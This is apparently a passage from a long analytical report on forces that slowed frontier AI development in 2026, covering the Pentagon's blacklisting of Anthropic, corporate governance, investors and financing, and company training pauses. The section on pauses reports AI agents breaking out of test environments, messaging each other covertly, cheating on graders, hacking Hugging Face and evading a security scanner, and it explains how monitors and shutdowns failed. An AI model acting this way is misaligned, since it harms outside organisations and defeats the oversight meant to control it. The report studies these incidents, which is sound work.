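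On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". If openly refusing a use makes a supplier a security risk, other companies that want to keep their government customers have a reason not to state any limits.

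On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, Anthropic cannot supply the department's sensitive systems, but Lin's ruling protects its business with other agencies and its unrelated business with military contractors.

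### Support from rivals' staff, and rivals' contracts

Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Employees of two of those suppliers, Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. More than 300 people at Google and 60 at OpenAI had signed by the day of Hegseth's deadline, and the total later reached nearly 1,000.

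Refusals are far more effective when companies make them jointly. Suppose four companies have good enough models, and each has an 80% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all four refuse only 41% of the time, so the department finds a willing supplier 59% of the time. If they all follow the same decision, it finds one only 20% of the time. The letter was an attempt to coordinate the companies' decisions.

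OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night that Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. Altman said he shared Anthropic's two limits, but the agreement allowed all lawful purposes and relied largely on existing law and policy to rule out the uses those limits covered. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. After criticism from employees and the public, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal. xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Google later signed the agreement that Alex Turner had tried to change from inside the company.

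Pressure from staff may therefore have improved the wording of OpenAI's contract, but it did not stop any of the three companies from replacing Anthropic. It may have been more useful in court. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in California warning that the punishment would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI. Lin cited the brief when she ruled that the government's measures would deter people from speaking.

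### How hard it was to replace Claude

The Pentagon ordered its staff in early March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September, about a week after the deadline, Michael said 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and Maven had moved months earlier. Later that month the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several sources told the BBC that Claude was still in use until early October, including in operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). A former defence official told the BBC that such systems were not "plug and play" and that removing them was painful.

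Replacing Claude therefore took about seven months, even with a presidential order. The military kept using Claude until the alternatives were ready, so it was never without a frontier model. Cutting off service immediately would have left a gap, but Anthropic had promised not to disrupt military operations, and Trump had threatened it with criminal consequences if it failed to help with the transition.

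Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had pushed for the change and so had a motive to say this. Another official told Vincent that four hours of work on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer. The official blamed this mostly on the government's platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect a model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

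The government did not entirely give up Anthropic's technology either. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Claude Mythos Preview, the model with unusual hacking ability. The administration was still divided over the company in September, when a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

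Anthropic kept its policy and lost its contract, but the Pentagon still had access to frontier AI. It is not public whether the department has used any company's model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the refusal prevented or delayed either use. The refusal did not slow the development of more capable models at Anthropic or elsewhere. The Pentagon changed how it buys AI. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake and that he now prioritized having several, which will make it easier to replace the next company that refuses.

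## Boards, shareholders and lenders

Managers accept or refuse military contracts, but they answer to a board of directors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are Delaware corporations, and under Delaware law the board directs the business. The board can order managers to stop a training run and dismiss a chief executive who refuses. Shareholders usually cannot give such an order, but they elect directors and vote on resolutions, most of which are not binding. Lenders have no vote, but they can refuse the next loan or attach conditions to it.

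Whoever chooses the directors has the most control over how fast a developer moves. At most companies, the shareholders with the most votes choose them, and those shareholders usually want profits. OpenAI and Anthropic gave much of this power to people who are supposed to put the public first.

### OpenAI's board against its staff

In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its six directors chose their own successors. OpenAI told investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation", and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

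On Friday 17 November, four of the directors, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chair, resigned from the company. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

Investors spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back, and some considered suing. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so staff stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. Microsoft also offered jobs to any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening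 to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Microsoft soon got a non-voting observer seat.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman throughout, and no court had overruled them. But if they had held out, they would have been running a company with almost no staff. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave credible, because nobody had to fear leaving alone or losing their income. Even letting OpenAI collapse would not have slowed the research, since the same people would have carried on at Microsoft.

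The directors were not clearly trying to slow anything down, so their dismissal of Altman is an imperfect test of restraint. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which would have made them hard to oversee. Directors who asked for a specific delay and explained the danger might keep more of their staff. Even so, OpenAI's employees opposed the directors whose job was to restrain the company, using the same bargaining power that Google's employees had used to end Google's part in Maven. Employees who own shares can have the same reasons as investors to resist a slowdown.

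### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, objected, and OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that it removed the limit on investors' returns, which had been 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. In return, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion at the time, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

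OpenAI's foundation owns only a minority of the company, but a special class of shares lets it appoint and remove all the directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires those directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

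The committee's power to halt training is less clear. It oversees safety practices in the development and deployment of models, and it has a right of approval over company actions in that area. But both attorneys general mention only releases when they describe what it can halt. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract that sets out the right of approval nor its definition of a safety and security decision. If the committee tried to stop a training run, it might first have to argue with the company about whether it had the power to do so.

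The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against this claim, but it would be stronger if the public knew how long the delays lasted and how much they hurt the business.

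According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. To replace the company's directors, the other two would need four more votes for a majority, all from people voting against a board they belong to.

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, became the second of these independent directors in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers could slow development "as necessary". He also joined the safety committee, so at least one of its members openly regards slowing down as part of the job.

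Committee members work part-time, however, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. The members may learn of a danger too late to do much about it. On 27 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". It is not public whether anyone told the committee.

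The attorneys general have some power to enforce the agreement. OpenAI must meet California's officials regularly and give them 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change in the company's mission or control. California can take disputes to a court in San Francisco. But the agreement does not let either state order a pause in training. OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the foundation's powers will survive the listing.

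### Anthropic's trust, founders and staff

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for investors, describes a "novel" structure in which different groups elect different directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains its five classes of shares:

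| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and founders | At most 49.9% of general votes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specific matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

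The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. In October they included the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They choose four of the seven directors and can stop company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The trust agreement is not public (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026), so the exact extent of their power is hard to check.

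Anthropic's trust fills four of the seven board seats, but its power over one of them is limited. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that when the trust fills that seat, or removes its director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees. The founders elect the other three directors, so they need only one more for a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

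OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave before their board gave way, whereas Anthropic's staff would get a vote. If the trust tried to install a director who favoured a long halt, the outcome could depend on whether employees worried more about AI or about their shares. Most of Anthropic's employees did not sign the July statement on pacing.

An empty seat also weakens the trust. In October, one of its four board seats was vacant, leaving three trust directors and three others. According to loops, the chief executive broke ties under the rules before the listing.

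The founders' control does not depend on their wealth. The seven of them each own about 240 million shares, together roughly 10% of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. A special share would keep them at 50.1% of general votes even after that. If most of them cannot agree, the special share's votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The special share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days.

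Anthropic's directors have a weaker duty to put safety first than OpenAI's directors do. They must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. 凤凰网科技 reports that this protects them from lawsuits by investors angry about a safety decision. The duty to balance these interests lets directors slow down but does not oblige them to. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic would pace development only if the whole industry did, and that its business plan relies on recursive self-improvement.

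### Shareholder votes

Investors in the larger technology companies have tried to influence AI policy through shareholder resolutions. In December 2023, 21% of votes at Microsoft supported a request by the investment firm Arjuna Capital for a report on misinformation made with AI. Similar requests got about 18% at Alphabet and 17% at Meta in 2024. At Amazon that year, about 10% supported an American trade union federation's proposal for a board committee on AI. A December 2024 request for Microsoft to report on how it obtains training data got more support, at 36%. None of these proposals asked a company to develop AI more slowly.

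In 2025 shareholders rejected every outside proposal at all four companies. More than 60 Microsoft investors had asked how well the company checks that customers do not use its technology to violate human rights, citing the Israeli military. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of Microsoft's largest shareholders, backed a separate request for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. Even if these requests had passed, they would have produced reports and left the contracts in place. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped ruling on most companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals, which made it easier to keep them off the ballot in 2026.

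Amazon and Microsoft give each share one vote. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold shares with ten votes each. Meta has about 2.2 billion ordinary shares and 340 million ten-vote shares, nearly all of which belong to Mark Zuckerberg. With 13% of the shares, he controls about 3.4 billion of the 5.6 billion votes, or 61%. A resolution he opposes gets 990 million votes, or just under 18%, if it wins 45% of the ordinary shares. Even if it wins all of them, it fails with 39% of the vote.

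The low totals at Meta and Alphabet therefore considerably understate support among ordinary shareholders. If everyone voted, the 17% at Meta in 2024 would mean that about 43% of the ordinary shares were in favour. A company may want to keep those investors happy, but it does not have to, and if they sell their shares to somebody else, no money leaves the company.

A founder who controls a company can slow its AI development or refuse to, even if outside shareholders disagree. Zuckerberg opposes a slowdown, and Meta's outside shareholders could not force him to accept one. Anthropic's outside shareholders likewise could not force Amodei to speed up.

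### The price of computing power

Investors have more influence when a company needs new money. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and is expected to earn $2.5 billion a year, after running costs, for five years. If the company can raise money at 6% a year, those earnings are worth about $10.5 billion today, so the project is worthwhile. At 9%, they are worth only $9.7 billion, and the company should not build it. The same is true if the rate stays at 6% but expected earnings fall to $2.3 billion a year. Falling share prices have a similar effect, because a company whose shares halve in value must sell twice as many to raise the same amount.

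OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer that depends on new funding. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it was spending about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Fortune, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion and had barely changed in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If it is not, it will have to persuade investors to cover larger losses or spend less on computing power.

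Anthropic is in a stronger position. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, an adjusted operating margin of 11%, and $131 billion in hand before the listing. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, estimates that the company kept about $117 billion from the listing and an accompanying private sale. The $131 billion and $117 billion together cover less than a third of its roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, so it still needs customers to pay for most of the rest.

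Some investors are also suppliers. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers financing to help it pay, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Such a supplier earns more when Anthropic uses more computing power, so it has little reason to press for restraint. It could also lose money as a seller, lender and shareholder at once if demand for AI is weaker than expected.

The Bank of England warned about this kind of arrangement in late November. According to Reuters, its Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this could make stress in one area spread more easily. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits. Axios reported that roughly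 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI, so many savers and politicians have reason to fear a sudden slowdown.

### Doubts about profit and concern for safety

A shortage of money could slow AI more than any shareholder resolution. It would affect many competitors at once, so no company would have to trust its rivals to slow down too. But the slowdown would be uneven. Google can pay for research out of its advertising profits, and a government can keep funding a laboratory that private investors have given up on. The companies most dependent on borrowing would fall behind first, whether or not they were careful about safety.

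A slowdown caused by a shortage of money would not necessarily make anyone safer. A company that runs short may cut its safety team along with its computing budget, or release a model early to bring in revenue. It may keep the research that could help it catch up with rivals and cancel harmless projects. It will also speed up again when lenders return, even if nobody has solved the problems that worried its staff. In a slowdown for safety, the company would instead stop the dangerous work, use the time to make it less dangerous, and resume only after succeeding.

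Financial and safety motives for slowing down can overlap. An investor who expects a disaster to bring lawsuits or new laws has a financial reason to want caution, and a company short of chips can describe a delay as responsible. A company's use of the time is better evidence of its motive than its statements. If it had the money and chips to continue but moved them into security and testing, concern for safety is the more likely explanation.

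### How investors reacted to Amodei

Anthropic was not yet publicly traded in September, when Amodei's essay called for a slower pace, so there was no share price to show how investors reacted. They bought $81 billion of shares two months later, which suggests that the essay did not deter many of them. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for a company that must balance their interests against humanity's. The shares sold at $83 and closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading. Investors may also have given the essay little weight because Anthropic, in Mowshowitz's view, played down in its filing how much it would sacrifice for safety.

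The reaction to revenue was clearer. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's value in prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news of its third-quarter results, because people had hoped for more than 45% revenue growth in three months.

On 30 November, 11 days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its latest model by at least six weeks. The shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise added roughly $250 billion to the company's value. ABC News gives no reason for it, and one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. They might have expected it to cost little, or bought for some other reason. But the shares did not fall that day, as a manager who opposed slowing down might have predicted they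 would. A delay long enough for OpenAI or Google to take Anthropic's customers would be a harder test of investors' support.

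## Pauses and delays that companies imposed on themselves

Anthropic's six-week delay came at the end of a year in which it and OpenAI repeatedly held back their models, mostly after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The most serious break-in began inside OpenAI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had blocked internet access in many of the training tasks and intended the agents to work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around both restrictions and began leaving each other messages in a shared internal service. One team at the company noticed some of this in late May. By 4 July the agents' activity had crashed the service, but the people leading the response did not know about the messages. They rebuilt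 the service, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests.

One test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those tasks started looking for answers outside the company. From 9 July they broke into services including Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) reports breaches of four other platforms. Most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating but wrongly expected the automatic grader to reject them, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

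OpenAI's security staff discovered the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion. They began shutting down the tests that day, and the company made its role public on 21 July. OpenAI later calculated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

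| Start | What stopped | What continued | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 19 July | Running frontier models in research systems, if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Work without such tools | Job by job, as OpenAI secured each one |
| Probably by 4 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research and products | After two weeks |
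| 7 August | Work on the upcoming model Astra, and other cyber research, that fell short of new security rules | Astra work that met the rules | Job by job, as OpenAI moved each one to more secure systems |

When Altman said in July that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, he probably meant the immediate stop. It would have interrupted a lot of reinforcement learning, which often involves tools. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the stop and the pause as different measures, but they may have overlapped, since OpenAI gave no start date for the pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts only one halt before September.

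OpenAI described the two-week pause as already over on 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities until the night of 6 August, so the break-in is the likelier trigger. However, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI as telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Forlini also says this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

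The pause took OpenAI some time and computing power. Its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two weeks ended, and the run was still on hold on 26 August. But two days later, OpenAI began training Astra's more powerful successor.

Astra was a different case because a written OpenAI policy already covered it. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety policy, requires extra safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even if nobody plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and the board's safety committee oversees them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level in cybersecurity, meaning it could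 find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was on sale by 8 September, about a month after the first warning. It is unclear how much sooner OpenAI would otherwise have released it.

### The September pause and the new controls

On 20 September a research model working on a search task was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

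At first OpenAI stopped only that run. According to its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all tool use by those models. It announced this wider pause on 25 September. OpenAI dates the whole pause from 20 September to 1 October, but most of its strongest models may have been stopped for only about six days.

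Before restarting, OpenAI required itself to confirm the repair and attack its own system again to look for other gaps. It abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned a new one with better alignment training. Abandoning a run costs more than delaying it because the company loses training it has already paid for.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's current controls. Frontier training has no live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a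 model has reached the internet.

Stopping the work within 35 seconds of an order would not have helped much in September, because almost all the time lost that day came between the alert and the order. OpenAI's August rules gave staff up to 30 minutes after the most serious alerts to establish that they were false alarms before they had to stop the work. The automatic stop matters more, and it failed. Outsiders would learn more from evidence of how often it works in realistic tests than from the 35-second figure.

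OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, gives some results from tests of the containment. The company's own models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. The tests are meant to find such weaknesses before an unsupervised model does, but these findings are also a reason to doubt that the latest repairs are the last. The safety cases are unfinished too. In September, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

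OpenAI temporarily stopped its staff from using a new model that had deliberately got around a security scanner, and rebuilt the safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions. Unlike a delayed public release, this kind of pause also stops the company's researchers from using the model.

### Models that companies kept from the public

Developers withheld models long before 2026. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic finished a first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and did not release it, partly to avoid starting a race. The race started anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Google had also kept a capable chatbot, LaMDA, from the public. Two of its researchers, frustrated by that caution, had left in 2021 to found Character.AI. Google announced a public chatbot less than ten weeks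 after ChatGPT came out.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for a narrower purpose, to let selected organisations repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Axios reported that the model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave only those organisations access, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction gave defenders a nine-week head start on the public and did not apply to Anthropic's own researchers.

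### Anthropic's training pause and its next model

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after an outside testing environment mistakenly gave them internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test, in which the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards in all of these tests.

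Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk training tasks were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* reports that the company gave no date for resuming the outside tests.

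On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its partial pause was probably already under way. The statement is consistent with that pause if Anthropic meant only that it did not need to stop developing a whole model, but outsiders who read it would not have known that some training had stopped.

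Starting in April, Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. The move began before the summer's incidents, so they cannot have been the original reason for it. It probably slowed new features more than research, since the engineers had been building products.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a six-week delay to pretraining Anthropic's next model, though no incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he was prepared to postpone pretraining further. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Researchers could still improve existing models during those weeks with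 the training that follows pretraining, so Anthropic may lose less than six weeks of progress.

Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. He wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement and presented the wait as a small first step towards one. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the company gives up only two weeks of the new model's extra help.

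A fixed wait is simple to state and check, but it ends on the fifteenth day whatever the safety staff have found. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, argued in August that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a set delay. OpenAI's September pause was closer to what she described, since it ended only when the company judged that its tests were complete. The drawback of such a condition is that the company deciding whether it has been met is the one that wants to restart.

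### What company policies promise

In September 2023, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would delay development if it had a significant lead and saw a serious risk of catastrophe, but it did not promise to stop while rivals were close behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

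Those terms resemble the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is small. Yet Anthropic disclosed both of its 2026 training delays after dropping the stronger commitment, and the November delay went beyond what the new terms clearly required. Amodei says Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say how it would decide that.

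OpenAI can also change its own framework. In the 2025 version, the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. On 18 August, less than two weeks after Astra had triggered the rule on development, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of it dated from 2023, when its most dangerous thresholds were still hypothetical. The new rules may well be stricter, but a limit that a company can rewrite upon reaching it is a weaker commitment than one it needs outside permission to change.

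California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that ignored its own rule on pausing could face a fine. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as only the second leading developer to disclose a pause. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had therefore announced no comparable pause by 2 September. They may have stopped some work privately, as Anthropic did for weeks before disclosing its summer pause.

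Google DeepMind wrote in a 2024 policy that it would pause development or release if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the right protections were ready. Meta wrote in a 2025 policy that it would stop developing a model if the company could not reduce a critical risk.

Meta had an incident much like Anthropic's. In early August, it disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company mistakenly gave the model internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). An incident alone evidently does not make every company announce a pause. The attitude of a company's leaders probably matters too, and Zuckerberg had publicly opposed a slowdown the week before Meta's disclosure.

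### What part staff dissent played

Some people in the industry credited the *Pacing the Frontier* statement with the summer's pauses. Roon, a commentator on X whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, suggested that they were a success for it. But OpenAI's first pause began about a week before the statement came out on 28 July. The statement could have influenced the later pauses, though Anthropic's came directly after its own incidents. Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, so it was not simply a demand staff imposed on reluctant managers.

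Resignations are a more plausible influence. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios in August that even more researchers would leave OpenAI if the company did not pause. It had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who worked on safety or alignment, though Axios did not give their reasons. In September Altman told staff at a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects this to resignations, former researchers' warnings and security incidents.

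Politicians were also pressing OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action about a week before the August announcement, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). If the two-week pause had begun by 4 August, his threat came too late to cause it, but it may have given the company a reason to publicise the pause.

Commercial motives are harder to rule out. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to look careful. Nolan describes them as competing to seem more attentive to safety without losing customers to each other. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Pausing some training could have freed chips for paying customers and offset some of the cost of the pause, but there is no direct evidence that OpenAI paused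 for that reason.

Incidents best explain when most of the training pauses began. Dissent may have made the pauses longer or broader, but this is hard to measure because nobody knows what managers would have done if employees had been content. The November delay is the most likely case of internal pressure working without an emergency. But the person who pressed hardest in public for a slower pace was Anthropic's chief executive, who could get his way without threatening to resign.

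One OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May, before the break-in at Hugging Face, but those signs did not reach the people who led the response in July. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable slowing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

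## Divisions within the United States government

Company leaders who say they cannot slow down alone often ask the government to set rules for everyone. Congress can do that by passing a law, or a federal agency can hold back individual models. A law needs a majority in the House of Representatives, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Courts can later strike the law down.

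Disagreement within the government tends to preserve the default, so it slows AI companies if they need permission to proceed, but not if they may proceed until the government agrees to stop them. For example, if the House, the Senate and the president each have an even chance of accepting a limit on AI, and decide independently, the limit becomes law one time in eight. If a company instead needs three agencies to approve a new model, and each independently has an even chance of agreeing, at least one of them holds the model back seven times in eight. These odds are only illustrative, because real officials do not decide independently. Members of a party, for instance, tend to follow their president.

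In 2026 no federal law required permission to train or release a frontier model. For some models, the administration acted as though one did.

### Three factions around the president

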